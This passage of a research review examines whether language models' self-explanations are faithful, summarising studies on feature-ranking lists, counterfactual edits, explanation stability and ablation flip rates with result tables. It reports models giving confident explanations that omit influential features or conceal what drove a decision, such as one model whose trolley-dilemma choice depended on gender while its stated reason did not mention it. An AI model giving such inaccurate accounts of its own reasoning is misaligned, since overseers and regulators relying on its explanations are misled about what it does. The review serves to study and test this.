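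*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to summaries and to answers drawn from a document. Its method, MExGen, drops parts of the document and scores how similar the model's new reply is to the original. To limit the number of queries, it starts with large units such as sentences and splits only the most important ones into phrases and words. In the paper's illustration, a model given a short passage replies that Beyoncé was born and raised in Houston. Without the part about Houston, it replies that the passage doesn't include this information, and the similarity falls to 0.01. Without "and raised", it replies that she was born in Houston, and the similarity is 0.4, even though the birthplace hasn't changed.

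Monteiro Paes and colleagues report that MExGen's scores were more faithful than self-explanations, including those of DeepSeek-V3, a much more capable model than those Fayyaz and colleagues tuned. But MExGen had an advantage, because it finds important parts by removing them, and the test scores explanations by how much removing the parts they identify matters. Huang and colleagues noticed the same advantage for occlusion when they counted how often removing the top word flipped the answer. The result is good evidence that asking a model which parts of its input matter is a poor substitute for measuring its behaviour, but it doesn't show how useful self-explanations are when those measurements can't be made.

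### Top-three lists in newer models

Pawar and colleagues tested whether newer models name the right features and rank them in the right order. They wrote 100 invented client profiles for the adviser task and 100 chatbot prompts for the risk task, each prompt combining an ordinary request with three or four risky passages from different categories. Each model gave its decision and listed its top three features. The researchers then measured the necessity and sufficiency of the features. To measure necessity, they substituted contrasting values in the client profiles and deleted passages from the chatbot prompts.

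For each response, they correlated the stated order of the three features with the measured scores. These are the averages over responses.

| Model | Adviser, necessity | Adviser, sufficiency | Risk, necessity | Risk, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.181 | 0.169 | 0.479 | 0.603 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.571 | 0.273 | 0.573 | 0.698 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.153 | 0.265 | 0.014 | 0.354 |
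| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 0.194 | 0.288 | 0.414 | 0.524 |
| GPT-5.4, low | 0.428 | 0.515 | 0.429 | 0.589 |
| GPT-5.4, medium | 0.452 | 0.450 | 0.475 | 0.637 |
| GPT-5.4, high | 0.353 | 0.498 | 0.356 | 0.480 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.462 | 0.373 | 0.711 | 0.755 |
| Average | 0.349 | 0.354 | 0.431 | 0.580 |

Every correlation is positive, so the order carried some information. An average of 0.35 would result if the order were perfect in 35 per cent of responses and random in the rest. GPT-5.4 counts as four of the eight models, but counting it once barely changes the averages, except that the average for sufficiency in the adviser task drops to 0.30.

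The averages exclude responses in which all three features had the same score, because the correlation is undefined for them. For example, a response is excluded if changing any of the three fields always changed the adviser, even though the model had named three influential fields.

No model was best throughout. Sonnet 5 had the highest correlation with necessity for advisers but was well behind three of the GPT-5.4 settings on sufficiency. Pawar and colleagues also tried four prompts that told the model how to construct or check its explanation, for instance by imagining what would happen if a feature were different. None consistently improved the match with necessity.

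### Influential features left out

A list can rank its three features correctly and still omit a feature with a higher score. Pawar and colleagues therefore compared the highest-scoring uncited feature with the lowest-scoring cited one. In the adviser task, the uncited feature scored higher in 57.6 per cent of responses under necessity and 58.1 per cent under sufficiency. In the risk task, the figures were 25.8 and 8.9 per cent.

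The risk task has fewer inputs to omit, so its lower figures don't mean that the explanations were better. A prompt contains at most four risky passages, so a list of three can omit only one, and a correct list omits none when the prompt has three. A client profile has 18 fields, so a list of three omits 15.

For the same reason, the adviser figure is weaker evidence against the models' lists than it seems. Without ties, three fields drawn at random would have a 1 in 816 chance of being the three strongest. In about 42 per cent of responses, no unlisted field scored higher than a listed one. Each score comes from only three trials, so ties raise this share and noise lowers it. The exact rate of omissions is uncertain, but the lists were neither random nor reliably complete.

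The uncited fields could matter a great deal. In the adviser task, the strongest uncited field had an average necessity of 0.698, compared with 0.731 for the field the model cited first, 0.583 for the second and 0.482 for the third. Under sufficiency, the strongest uncited field scored higher than all three cited fields.

As a set, the cited fields did better, with an average necessity of 0.584 compared with 0.561 for the three strongest uncited fields. Pawar and colleagues chose the uncited fields by their measured scores, which tilted the comparison in favor of those fields, so a near tie is a respectable result for the model. Someone who tested only the three cited fields would find real influences but could miss others just as strong.

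A longer list doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In a pilot with 40 inputs per task, Pawar and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 without reasoning to rank all available features. In the adviser task, average necessity fell from 0.359 for the third-ranked feature to 0.208 for the fourth, but in 55 per cent of responses at least one lower-ranked feature had higher necessity than the weakest of the top three. In the risk task, average necessity rose from 0.202 for the third-ranked feature to 0.667 for the fourth.

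### Citation frequency across many inputs

Pawar and colleagues also counted how often the models cited each feature across all inputs, and compared these frequencies with the features' average necessity and sufficiency scores. For the 18 client fields, citation frequency had a correlation of 0.903 with necessity and 0.808 with sufficiency. Financial goals, age and investible assets stood out in both the explanations and the measurements.

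For the eight risk categories, the correlations were 0.690 and 0.500. With so few categories, neither would be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The models cited jailbreak attempts, which try to get around a chatbot's safety rules, more often than any other category, but harmful requests and requests for illegal advice both had more influence on the rating. A reviewer who relied on the citation counts would therefore misjudge which categories affected the rating most.

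The 0.903 is based on mention frequencies across many inputs, each with one explanation at temperature 0. An importance score for a single loan application would instead use the mention frequency across many explanations of the same decision. High agreement for the first kind of frequency doesn't imply high agreement for the second.

A model that knows which fields usually matter in lending can cite each field as often as decisions depend on it without giving the right reason for a particular rejection. Suppose that 60 of 100 loan decisions depend only on income and 40 only on debt. The model names one field per application, choosing debt in 40 of the cases that depend on income and income in all the others. It names income 60 times and debt 40 times, which matches the true shares, but it explains only 20 of the 100 decisions correctly.

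The correlation across fields (0.903) is much higher than the correlation within individual responses (0.349), partly because of averaging and partly because the two cover different sets of fields. The correlation across fields covers all 18, including those that rarely matter, which are easy to rank at the bottom. The correlation within a response covers only the three fields that the model ranked as most important, which are harder to tell apart.

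### Reasoning effort

GPT-5.4 can write out reasoning before it replies, and a setting controls how much it writes. Pawar and colleagues counted the responses that left out a feature with higher sufficiency than the weakest feature the response cited.

| Reasoning effort | Adviser task | Risk task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 25% |
| Low | 60% | 12% |
| Medium | 48% | 9% |
| High | 40% | 3% |

With 100 inputs per task, a single drop, such as the one from 60 to 48 per cent, could be due to chance, but the overall drop is too large to be. The order of the cited features didn't improve in the same way. In the adviser task, its correlation with necessity rose from 0.194 without reasoning to 0.452 at medium effort, then fell to 0.353 at high effort.

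More reasoning may have helped GPT-5.4 report its decisions better, but it may also have changed the decisions. If a model that reasons longer bases its choice on a few prominent fields, a list of three fields will cover more of what matters, even if the model is no better at explaining itself. Comparing the measured scores at each setting could help distinguish these possibilities.

The Claude models also show that choosing features and ordering them are different skills. In the adviser task, Sonnet 5 omitted a field with higher necessity more often than Opus 4.6 did (in 64 per cent of responses, compared with 51 per cent), but it ordered its three fields much better.

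### Predicting answers to related inputs

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a model's explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do next. They turned records from seven datasets, on subjects such as heart disease, staff turnover and moral dilemmas, into questions with two possible answers. In each trial, one of 18 models answered a question and explained its answer. A second model then predicted the first model's answer to a similar question, once without the explanation and once with it. For six of the datasets, the similar question came from a real record that differed from the original in at most two features, which avoided many of the odd combinations of features that artificial edits can create.

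If $A_0$ is the predictor's accuracy without the explanation and $A_1$ its accuracy with it, the normalised gain is

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}$$

A predictor whose accuracy rises from 70 to 80 per cent when given the explanation has gained 10 of the 30 points available, so the normalised gain is 33 per cent. The gain is 0 if the explanation doesn't help and negative if it lowers accuracy.

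Every model's explanations improved prediction on average across five predictors and 7,000 pairs of questions. The gains ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11.0 to 36.5 per cent after normalisation. The normalised gains varied by subject, from 6.0 per cent for moral dilemmas to 42.8 per cent for diabetes.

Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, whichever model wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model that gave the same answer but came from a different family.

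| Model family | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from another family's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every family, a model's own explanations had more predictive value than explanations from another family, by more than chance would explain. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models know something about themselves that an outside model doesn't. But the advantage is small, since explanations from another family gave 88 to 95 per cent of the gain. Most of the predictive value apparently came from reasons that any capable model would give for the same answer. Pawar and colleagues similarly found that different models cited similar features and largely ranked the shared ones in the same order, even though some models' lists matched their own behaviour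 much better than others' did.

Some explanations were badly misleading. In 5.8 to 15.1 per cent of cases for the ten models listed, all five predictors guessed wrong after reading the explanation. GPT-5.2, for example, had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, explaining that with equal numbers it would follow a principle of not intervening. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve, although its explanation had given no hint that gender mattered.

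Bias of this kind wasn't the main source of misleading explanations. When the models predicted incomes, changes in education and occupation raised the risk of a misleading explanation, while changes in sex, race and age made little difference. For breast cancer, a change in radiation therapy raised the risk by 83 per cent. Changes in the degree of malignancy had the most influence on the answers but didn't raise the risk. Mayne and colleagues suggest that models mostly have difficulty describing how they use relevant facts.

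Explanations can help an observer less when a model's answer to the same question varies from one query to the next. Mayne and colleagues sampled repeated answers from two models to estimate the highest possible gain. The estimate was 77.8 per cent for Qwen3-32B, whose explanations achieved 35.6 per cent, and 91.0 per cent for Gemma 3 27B, whose explanations achieved 34.9 per cent. Randomness therefore doesn't account for most of the shortfall from 100 per cent in either model.

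### Counterfactuals and model size

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested counterfactual explanations from ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1 billion to over 70 billion parameters. Each model classified a text, made a small edit to try to reverse the classification, and then classified the edited text. The edit counted as faithful if the classification flipped.

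Larger models succeeded more often, with a correlation of 0.87 between model size and flip rate. Each doubling in size went with an increase of about 12 percentage points in the flip rate. The edits of larger models also fell more often on words people had marked as evidence, with a correlation of 0.78.

Success at this task doesn't require much self-knowledge. A capable model can replace "wonderful" with "dreadful" in a film review and will then classify the review as negative, as would almost any other classifier. A fairer test of self-knowledge would use decisions on which models differ, and check whether each model's edits change its own decisions more often than those of other models.

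In one version, Kalyvas and colleagues had the model first identify the main reasons for its answer and then edit those parts of the text. The edits were smaller and closer to the human markings, but they flipped the answer less often. Asking for reasons therefore made the explanations more plausible but less faithful. A model asked for a list of important features may likewise give the ones that look like good reasons.

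The effect of model size seems to level off. Mayne and colleagues found that Qwen 3 models improved steadily with size and Gemma 3 models showed an upward trend, but commercial models showed no clear trend. In the adviser task of Pawar and colleagues, Opus 4.6 ranked its features less accurately than Sonnet 5 did.

### The argument that models cannot explain themselves

Sarkar (2024) argues in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that a self-explanation is not an explanation in the usual sense. When asked to explain an answer, a model runs again and predicts more text. A true account of how the model reached the answer would have to draw on facts about that process, such as the training data, the model's parameters or its internal activity. If the model has no access to these facts when it writes the explanation, the explanation can't reflect them. Asking for the answer and the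 explanation in one prompt doesn't help, since both are still predicted text. Sarkar calls such texts "exoplanations" because they are outside the process they are meant to describe.

Sarkar's example is a pair of New York lawyers who filed a brief citing nonexistent court cases that ChatGPT had generated. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it answered that it was. That answer came from the same kind of text prediction as the case itself, so it wasn't an independent check. Sarkar thinks such texts can still be useful by giving people arguments to weigh, provided that the interface makes clear what they are.

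The argument depends on the condition about access, which is uncertain. In a standard transformer, the design behind most language models, the computation for each new word uses intermediate results from all the earlier text, including the answer. Some information about how the model arrived at its answer may therefore be available when it writes the explanation. The architecture doesn't determine whether the model uses this information, so that has to be tested experimentally.

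The small advantage of own explanations in the study by Mayne and colleagues suggests that models use some information of this kind. Reasoning models might have drawn on the reasoning they wrote before answering, which other models couldn't see. The Gemma 3 models don't write such reasoning, and their advantage was the smallest, at 1.7 percentage points, but still clearly above zero. A model's parameters may also carry general tendencies that shape both its answers and its explanations, without the model looking back at a particular answer.

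Sarkar's conclusion is too strong if it means that self-explanations carry no information about the model that wrote them. These results don't refute it as a claim about mechanism, because a prediction test uses only inputs and outputs. The experiments also support his practical warning. A model writes just as fluently when it leaves out the most influential field, so an explanation's confident tone is no evidence that its list is complete.

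### Why useful explanations can be incomplete

Mayne and colleagues present their results as a positive case for self-explanations, while Pawar and colleagues stress that the lists are unreliable. Pawar and colleagues hold explanations to a much higher standard. They test whether an explanation names the three strongest features, while Mayne and colleagues test whether an observer does better with an explanation than without one.

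An explanation can easily pass one test and fail the other. Suppose a model's explanation for rejecting a loan names income and debt but omits the postcode, which also affected the decision. An observer uses the explanation to predict the model's decisions on similar applications, with the hypothetical results below.

| What differs in the similar application | Share of applications | Correct predictions without the explanation | Correct predictions with it |
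|---|---|---|---|
| income or debt | 40% | 60% | 90% |
| postcode | 20% | 60% | 50% |
| job tenure | 40% | 85% | 85% |
| all applications | 100% | 70% | 80% |

The normalised gain is 33 per cent, close to the best results that Mayne and colleagues found. But the explanation made the observer's predictions worse wherever the postcode differed, because the postcode wasn't on the list and the observer inferred that it didn't matter. The gains on income and debt outweigh this loss because those fields differ more often.

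The form of the explanations also contributes to the difference. The prediction study used free-text explanations, which can convey details that a top-three list leaves out, such as the direction and threshold in "Rejected because debt is more than half of income." The observer also needs to predict only one of two answers, while the adviser task has 13, so a small change in a minor field can tip the choice between two similar advisers.

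How much the omissions matter therefore depends on how the explanations are used. A bank that wants a rough idea of how its model will treat most applicants can learn something from them. But a regulator who suspects that the model uses postcodes can't rule this out because the explanations don't mention them, and would have to change the postcode and see whether the decision changes.

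## Whether stable explanations are more faithful

Instead of running ablations, a bank might ask the model for its reasons several times and trust the ones that recur. This works only if stable explanations are more likely to be faithful.

### Arguments for and against

The argument for treating stable explanations as more faithful is that random errors would differ from reply to reply. If a model picked two of the four loan fields at random, ten replies would all name the same pair about once in ten million tries. A real cause is the same in every run, so faithful replies should name it consistently. Tanneru and colleagues therefore suggest using agreement between explanations as a test of their faithfulness.

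Stable explanations may not be more faithful, because a model can also repeat an explanation out of habit, for example by citing income and debt as loan officers do. Pawar and colleagues warn that a model can return the same ranking repeatedly while its output depends more on other features.

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the replies report the real cause, a 25 per cent chance that they are random and a 25 per cent chance that they repeat a convention. Ten replies would all match 90 per cent of the time if they reported the real cause, and just as often if they repeated a convention. Ten matching replies would then practically rule out random guessing and raise the chance that they report the real cause to 67 per cent. More matching replies won't raise it further if a real cause and a convention are equally likely to produce them. If replies that reported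 the real cause all matched only half of the time, perhaps because three fields mattered about equally, the chance would rise only to 53 per cent.

Stability and faithfulness can therefore occur in any combination.

| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | The decision depends on income and debt, and every reply names them. | The decision depends on postcode, and every reply names income and debt. |
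| Unstable | Three fields matter equally, and each reply names two of them. | The decision depends on postcode, and each reply names a random pair of other fields. |

Unstable explanations can also be faithful when a model reasons before it answers. One run may reject the application after reasoning about the debt and another after reasoning about the income, so their explanations can differ while each is faithful to its own run.

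### An experiment with medical questions

In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) measured how repeatable explanations were and the effect of removing the concepts they cited. They gave six models 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, each describing a patient and listing five possible answers. The models wrote out their reasoning, listed three to five key clinical concepts, chose an answer and stated their confidence. Each model answered every question ten times at temperature 0.7.

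Bolla and colleagues compared the wording of the reasoning by turning each text into a vector with Sentence-BERT and averaging the cosine similarity over all 45 pairs of runs. They compared the lists of concepts by Jaccard overlap, and measured answer consistency as the share of runs that gave the same answer.

In the ablation test, each model answered the full question and cited five concepts. Bolla and colleagues then removed one concept at a time from the question and asked again. Their "causal faithfulness score" is a flip rate, the share of removals that changed the answer.

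| Model | Accuracy | Similarity of wording | Overlap of concepts | Answer consistency | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.13 | 0.92 | 0.25 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.11 | 0.92 | 0.33 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.91 | 0.13 |
| MedGemma | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.07 | 0.96 | 0.23 |
| OpenBioLLM | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.73 | 0.28 |

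Bolla and colleagues report that removing a cited concept changed the model's answer 23.3 per cent of the time, but the right figure is probably 25 per cent. The six flip rates in the table average 25 per cent, and so do the paper's separate rates for correct and incorrect answers when weighted by the number of each. Those rates were 21.2 per cent when the model's answer was correct and 39.8 per cent when it was wrong.

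Across the 900 model-question pairs, answer consistency had a Spearman correlation of −0.466 with the flip rate. It was negative for every model, ranging from −0.32 to −0.65. Bolla and colleagues conclude that a model that always gives the same answer may be relying on a stable shortcut, which it then justifies with plausible clinical language.

This correlation concerns the stability of answers, not of explanations. Bolla and colleagues give no corresponding figure for explanations, and the averages in the table are inconclusive. Across the six models, the flip rate correlates at −0.81 with similarity of wording but only −0.06 with overlap of concepts, and with so few models neither correlation is significant at the 5 per cent level.

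The two measures of explanation stability also give very different impressions of how stable the explanations are. An overlap of 0.03 to 0.14 between lists of five means that two runs shared about one concept at most. But the models named concepts in their own words, so "cleft palate" and "facial malformation" may have counted as different concepts, which would make the explanations look less stable than they were. Similarity of wording can make them look more stable than they were, because two texts about the same patient will look alike even if they rely on different findings.

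### Flips that need no ablation

OpenBioLLM gave its most common answer in 73 per cent of runs, so its answer often changed even when the question stayed the same. Its flip rate of 0.28 after ablation may be no higher than its baseline flip rate, which Bolla and colleagues do not subtract.

Their figures for answer consistency allow a rough estimate of the baseline. Let $p_k$ be the probability that the model gives answer $k$, and $a$ the probability of its most common answer. Two independent queries at the same temperature give different answers with probability $1 - \sum_k p_k^2$, which lies within these limits:

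$$1 - a \;\le\; 1 - \sum_k p_k^2 \;\le\; 2(1-a)$$

The limits also hold for averages over many questions. The baseline column below is a new calculation from the paper's published averages. The last column is one minus the paper's figure for answer stability under paraphrase, which is based on three GPT-4o-mini rewordings of each question.

| Model | Flip rate after removing a concept | Estimated baseline flip rate | Flip rate after paraphrase |
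|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.25 | 0.08 to 0.16 | 0.16 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.28 | 0.17 to 0.34 | 0.30 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.33 | 0.08 to 0.16 | 0.14 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.13 | 0.09 to 0.18 | 0.14 |
| MedGemma | 0.23 | 0.04 to 0.08 | 0.10 |
| OpenBioLLM | 0.28 | 0.27 to 0.54 | 0.51 |

Randomness alone could account for every changed answer from GLM, MiniMax and OpenBioLLM. For the other three models, removing a concept changed the answer more often than repeating the question would, by at least 9 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini, 15 for MedGemma and 17 for DeepSeek-R1.

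Randomness also produces a negative correlation, regardless of the explanations. If removing a concept never had any effect, the answer would flip only on questions where it already varied between runs, so the least consistent questions would have the highest flip rates. The higher flip rate for wrong answers could arise in the same way if models' answers vary more on questions they get wrong.

An unusual first answer makes this worse. Suppose a model answers B in nine runs out of ten but happens to answer A before the ablations. About 90 per cent of the removals will count as flips, even if none of them affected the answer. MedGemma had a flip rate of 0.90 on questions where its consistency was below 0.70. Its average consistency was 0.96, so at most about 16 of the 150 questions can be in that group, and a few unusual first answers could have had a large effect.

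All of this assumes that the ablation queries ran at a temperature of 0.7, like the repeated runs, but Bolla and colleagues do not state what temperature those queries used. If it was 0, repeated answers would mostly agree, and the estimated baseline would be too high. Even then, three of the models changed their answers at least as often after a paraphrase as after the removal of a concept, which is a reason for caution if both tests used the same setting. Paraphrasing is a demanding control, though, because it changes far more of the text than removing a concept does.

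### Concepts that are not in the question

In the paper's worked example, a newborn girl has a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single overriding great vessel. Her mother had been exposed to lithium and had a history of alcohol use disorder. GPT-4o-mini diagnosed DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder that can cause all of the girl's abnormalities, and so predicted a low level of parathyroid hormone. It cited five concepts.

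| Cited concept | Answer after removal |
|---|---|
| Congenital dysmorphic features | unchanged |
| Cardiac anomalies | changed |
| Maternal substance use | unchanged |
| DiGeorge syndrome | changed |
| Hypoparathyroidism | changed |

The case as printed doesn't mention DiGeorge syndrome, the diagnosis the model had to infer. Hypoparathyroidism is only paraphrased, in the answer option the model chose. It is therefore unclear what the researchers removed. If there was nothing to delete, they sent the same question again and the flips were random. If they deleted the findings that point to the syndrome, they removed several features at once. If they edited the answer option, they changed the available choices.

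The flip rate for this question is 3 out of 5 with these two concepts and 1 out of 3 without them. The answer was also unstable, since the model chose a different chromosomal disorder for one of the three paraphrases. Requiring the model to cite phrases from the question would have avoided the problem, because the researchers would have known exactly which text to remove.

### Why easy questions score low

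Easy questions tend to contain redundant evidence, such as symptoms, a scan and a blood test that all point to the same disease. Removing any one of these rarely changes the model's answer, so the flip rate is low even if the model used all three and cited them correctly.

The effect doesn't require perfect redundancy. Suppose the model chooses between two diagnoses, and each finding adds to the log-odds of one over the other (the logarithm of the first probability divided by the second). The findings add up to 4 in an easy case and 0.5 in a hard one, and in both cases the model cites a finding that contributes 1.

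| | Easy case | Hard case |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the original answer | 98% | 62% |
| Probability without the cited finding | 95% | 38% |
| Drop | 3 points | 24 points |

The finding has the same weight in both cases, and both explanations describe that weight equally accurately. At temperature 0, removing the finding would never change the easy answer and would always change the hard one. Easy answers are also more consistent, so redundancy, like randomness, produces a negative correlation between consistency and flip rate.

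The results fit this account. Bolla and colleagues grouped the questions by how well the six models did on them, and the flip rate rose with difficulty (correlation 0.408). MiniMax's rate was 0.035 on the 102 easy questions and 0.382 on the 23 hard ones. The researchers suggest that models rely more on shortcuts when a question is easy, but they also list redundant cues as a limitation of their test and recommend removing several concepts together. This would help to separate the two explanations, because removing all the cited findings should change a model's answer even to an easy question if the model used them, but not if it relied on a shortcut elsewhere in the text.

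### What remains of the findings

The objection about randomness does not undermine the result for MiniMax's most consistent questions. All ten runs gave the same answer to each of these questions, so the baseline flip rate should be close to zero. Removing a cited concept changed the answer only 4.3 per cent of the time, so a unanimous answer is poor evidence that any single cited concept was necessary. This result does not show whether the cited concepts mattered together.

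The evidence that different models reach the same answer for different reasons is weaker. On average, two models gave the same answer 81.2 per cent of the time, but the concepts they cited had an overlap of only 0.088. Bolla and colleagues treat this gap as a sign that models can agree on answers while reasoning differently. But two runs of the same model had an average overlap of only 0.07. Two different models apparently overlapped about as much as two runs of the same model, so varied wording may explain most of the gap.

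The experiment does show that consistency shouldn't serve as a substitute for ablation. It doesn't establish that consistent models explain themselves less faithfully.

### Studies that compare stability with other tests

Tanneru and colleagues found the opposite relationship when they compared agreement between explanations with faithfulness on five datasets of maths and common-sense questions. For lists of important words from InstructGPT, an early relative of ChatGPT, datasets with higher agreement also had higher faithfulness. For step-by-step reasoning, this held for four of the five datasets.

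Their faithfulness test for word lists replaced the important words with synonyms and checked whether a new explanation named the synonyms in the same positions. This is another test of stability, because a model that always lists the conventional words would pass by listing their synonyms next time. The test never checks whether changing a word affects the answer. The comparison also has only five data points, one for each dataset.

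For step-by-step reasoning, Tanneru and colleagues used early answering, in which the researcher cuts the reasoning short and asks for an answer. If the model often gives its original answer before reaching the end, the answer probably didn't depend on the later steps. Da, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Uncertainty of LLM Explanations*, used the same test on five models, with ten explanations for each question. They expected a negative correlation between how much the explanations varied and how faithful they were.

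Da and colleagues found that whether variation between explanations correlated positively or negatively with faithfulness depended on how they measured variation. One method compared the explanations as vectors, and its scores correlated positively with faithfulness in nine of ten combinations of model and dataset. Their own method compared the explanations as graphs of linked steps, and its scores correlated negatively in eight of the ten, reaching −0.43 for Llama 3.3 70B on maths problems. They take this as evidence for their method. However, it scores uncertainty by the variance of the distances between graphs, so ten explanations that were all equally far apart would count as certain.

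Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, examined uncertainty in the answer instead. They mapped which reasoning steps were needed to justify the answer, then measured how much the model's answer also depended on the other steps. They treated answers as less faithful when a larger share of their dependence was on these other steps. Across five models and three datasets, this share correlated with uncertainty in the answer at 0.330 to 0.796, so more certain answers tended to be more faithful.

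This seems to contradict Bolla and colleagues, but each score may depend on certainty because of how it is calculated. When an answer is nearly certain, removing one concept is unlikely to flip it, which lowers the score in the medical experiment. If the justifying steps already make the answer nearly certain, the other steps can add little, which improves the score used by Liu and colleagues. Liu and colleagues also measure dependence on earlier reasoning steps, whereas Bolla and colleagues measure dependence on the input. When Liu and colleagues scored the whole chain of reasoning, they found no clear association with answer uncertainty.

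Matton and colleagues came closest to comparing stability with faithfulness. They had repeated explanations and effect measurements for the same questions, but they did not test whether the more stable explanations were more faithful.

### Stability as a sign of a correct answer

Becker and Soatto (2024), in *Cycles of Thought*, use sampled explanations to estimate whether an answer is correct. Their method samples $N$ explanations $e_n$ for a question $q$. For each one, the model estimates the probability $\rho_n$ that the explanation follows logically from the question. The program then adds the explanation to the question, reads off the probability of each answer $a$, and averages the results:

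$$\hat p(a \mid q) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{\rho_n}{\sum_{m}\rho_m}\; p(a \mid q, e_n)$$

Confidence is high if the logically sound explanations all lead to the same answer. Becker and Soatto tested this measure on five multiple-choice datasets, with five explanations per question. They report the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer receives higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Uninformative scores would give 0.5. The average was 0.859 for GPT-4-turbo, compared with 0.801 for the best alternative, which sampled several answers and counted how often each occurred. For GPT-3.5-turbo the gain was small, from 0.789 to 0.802.

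A confidence score that predicts correct answers doesn't show that the explanations are faithful. A loan model could reject applicants because of their postcodes, consistently write sound explanations about their debts, and still predict correctly who will default. Becker and Soatto compare confidence with the correct answers but never alter the question to see which parts affected the model's answer.

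The same distinction limits what the medical experiment shows about self-consistency decoding. Bolla and colleagues present their negative correlation as a challenge to the idea that agreement between answers indicates reliability, but agreement can be a good guide to accuracy even if it is a poor guide to faithfulness. Self-consistency decoding uses agreement to find correct answers, and in their table the more consistent models are generally the more accurate ones.

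### An experiment that would separate the two

To find out whether stability predicts faithfulness, a researcher would have to measure both on the same inputs and control for how consistent the model's answers are. Loan applications with four fields would be suitable, because the researcher could test every field and every pair of fields.

For each application, the researcher would find the model's most common decision, then collect 50 explanations of that decision, with fixed names for the fields. The researcher would compute the stability score from half of the explanations and the faithfulness score from the other half. The faithfulness score could be, for example, the average number of named fields that are among the two with the largest measured dependence. Using separate halves prevents the same chance variation from affecting both scores.

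Measuring dependence would require 12 versions of the application: the original, one with harmless rewording, four with one field changed and six with two fields changed. With 100 queries for each version, all at the same temperature, each application would need 1,250 requests, including those for the explanations. A study of 200 applications would need 250,000 requests, most of them for a one-word answer. The researcher would then compare stable with unstable explanations among applications whose decisions were about equally consistent.

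The most informative applications would be those where the decision depends mainly on an unconventional field, such as the postcode. If stable explanations cite the postcode in these cases, stability is a useful sign of faithfulness. If they still cite income and debt, they agree because of convention, and the most stable explanations may be the most misleading. Applications decided mainly by income and debt are less informative because stable explanations will look faithful whether the model is reporting a cause or repeating a convention.

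## Checking sampled explanations with further queries

A full set of ablations is more trustworthy than self-explanations, which are often wrong, but it takes many more queries. A researcher can combine the two by treating each sampled explanation as a guess and testing it with further queries. Suppose the loan model's output states that a higher income would have led to approval. The researcher submits the application again with a higher income, and keeps the explanation only if the model now approves the application.

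This approach doesn't require the model to have access to its reasons for rejecting the applicant, because a correct explanation passes the test even if it was a lucky guess. But the samples must include the correct explanation.

### Counterfactuals that pass a check

In *Mind the Gap*, Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2025) tested models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on three classification tasks. They asked the models to explain their answers by extracting words from the input and by writing counterfactuals. The extracted words were plausible but not fully faithful. Randl and colleagues describe them as the model's "guess" at an explanation, based on its training data. Some of the counterfactuals failed to change the model's answer.

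The same group's earlier conference paper, *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models*, shows how such failures arise. In it, three models sorted 200 titles of food recalls into six classes of hazard, such as biological contamination and allergens, and judged 200 snippets of film reviews as positive or negative. In a separate chat, the researchers asked for a counterfactual, a version of the text that would change the answer with as few changed words as possible. The table gives the share of counterfactuals that changed the answer.

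| Model | Food recalls | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 11% | 39% |
| Gemma 7B | 41% | 95% |
| Llama 3 8B | 29% | 94% |

In the food recalls, the models could identify the important word but often edited it in a way that wouldn't change the class. The Gemma models tended to put "salmonella" in bold instead of replacing it, and Llama 3 replaced it with other hazards of the same class, such as E. coli. The researchers suggest naming the target class in the prompt. Film reviews have only one other class, which may be why the two larger models did so well on them.

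In the conference paper, the researchers also argue that self-explanations are faithful to the extent that they imitate human choices, which would explain the partial success of extracted words. When the researchers masked words in order of importance, the words people had marked did about as well as the words the models extracted.

Randl and colleagues sample varied candidate counterfactuals at a high temperature and submit each one to the model as a new input. They keep only the valid ones, meaning those that change the answer.

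### How many tries it takes

Randl and colleagues introduce a formula for estimating the number of tries. The standard calculation for this kind of problem treats the tries as independent. If each succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $m$ tries is $1-(1-p)^m$. For this chance to reach a target $c$, the researcher needs

$$m \ge \frac{\ln(1-c)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

With a success rate of 30 per cent and a target of 95 per cent, the right-hand side is 8.4, so nine tries are enough. A researcher who stops at the first success needs 3.3 tries on average. At Gemma 2B's rate of 11 per cent for food recalls, reaching the same target takes 26 tries.

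These numbers are too low if the success rate varies between texts. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026), a study of repeated sampling, defines the chance of success separately for each question and temperature. If half of the texts have a success rate of 50 per cent and the other half 10 per cent, the average is still 30 per cent, but nine tries succeed for only 81 per cent of the texts, and reaching 95 per cent takes 22. In the extreme case, 30 per cent of the texts always succeed and the rest never do, so extra tries achieve nothing. Llama 3's edits to food recalls could have this problem. If the model always replaces one bacterium with another, a new sample may name listeria instead of E. coli without changing the class.

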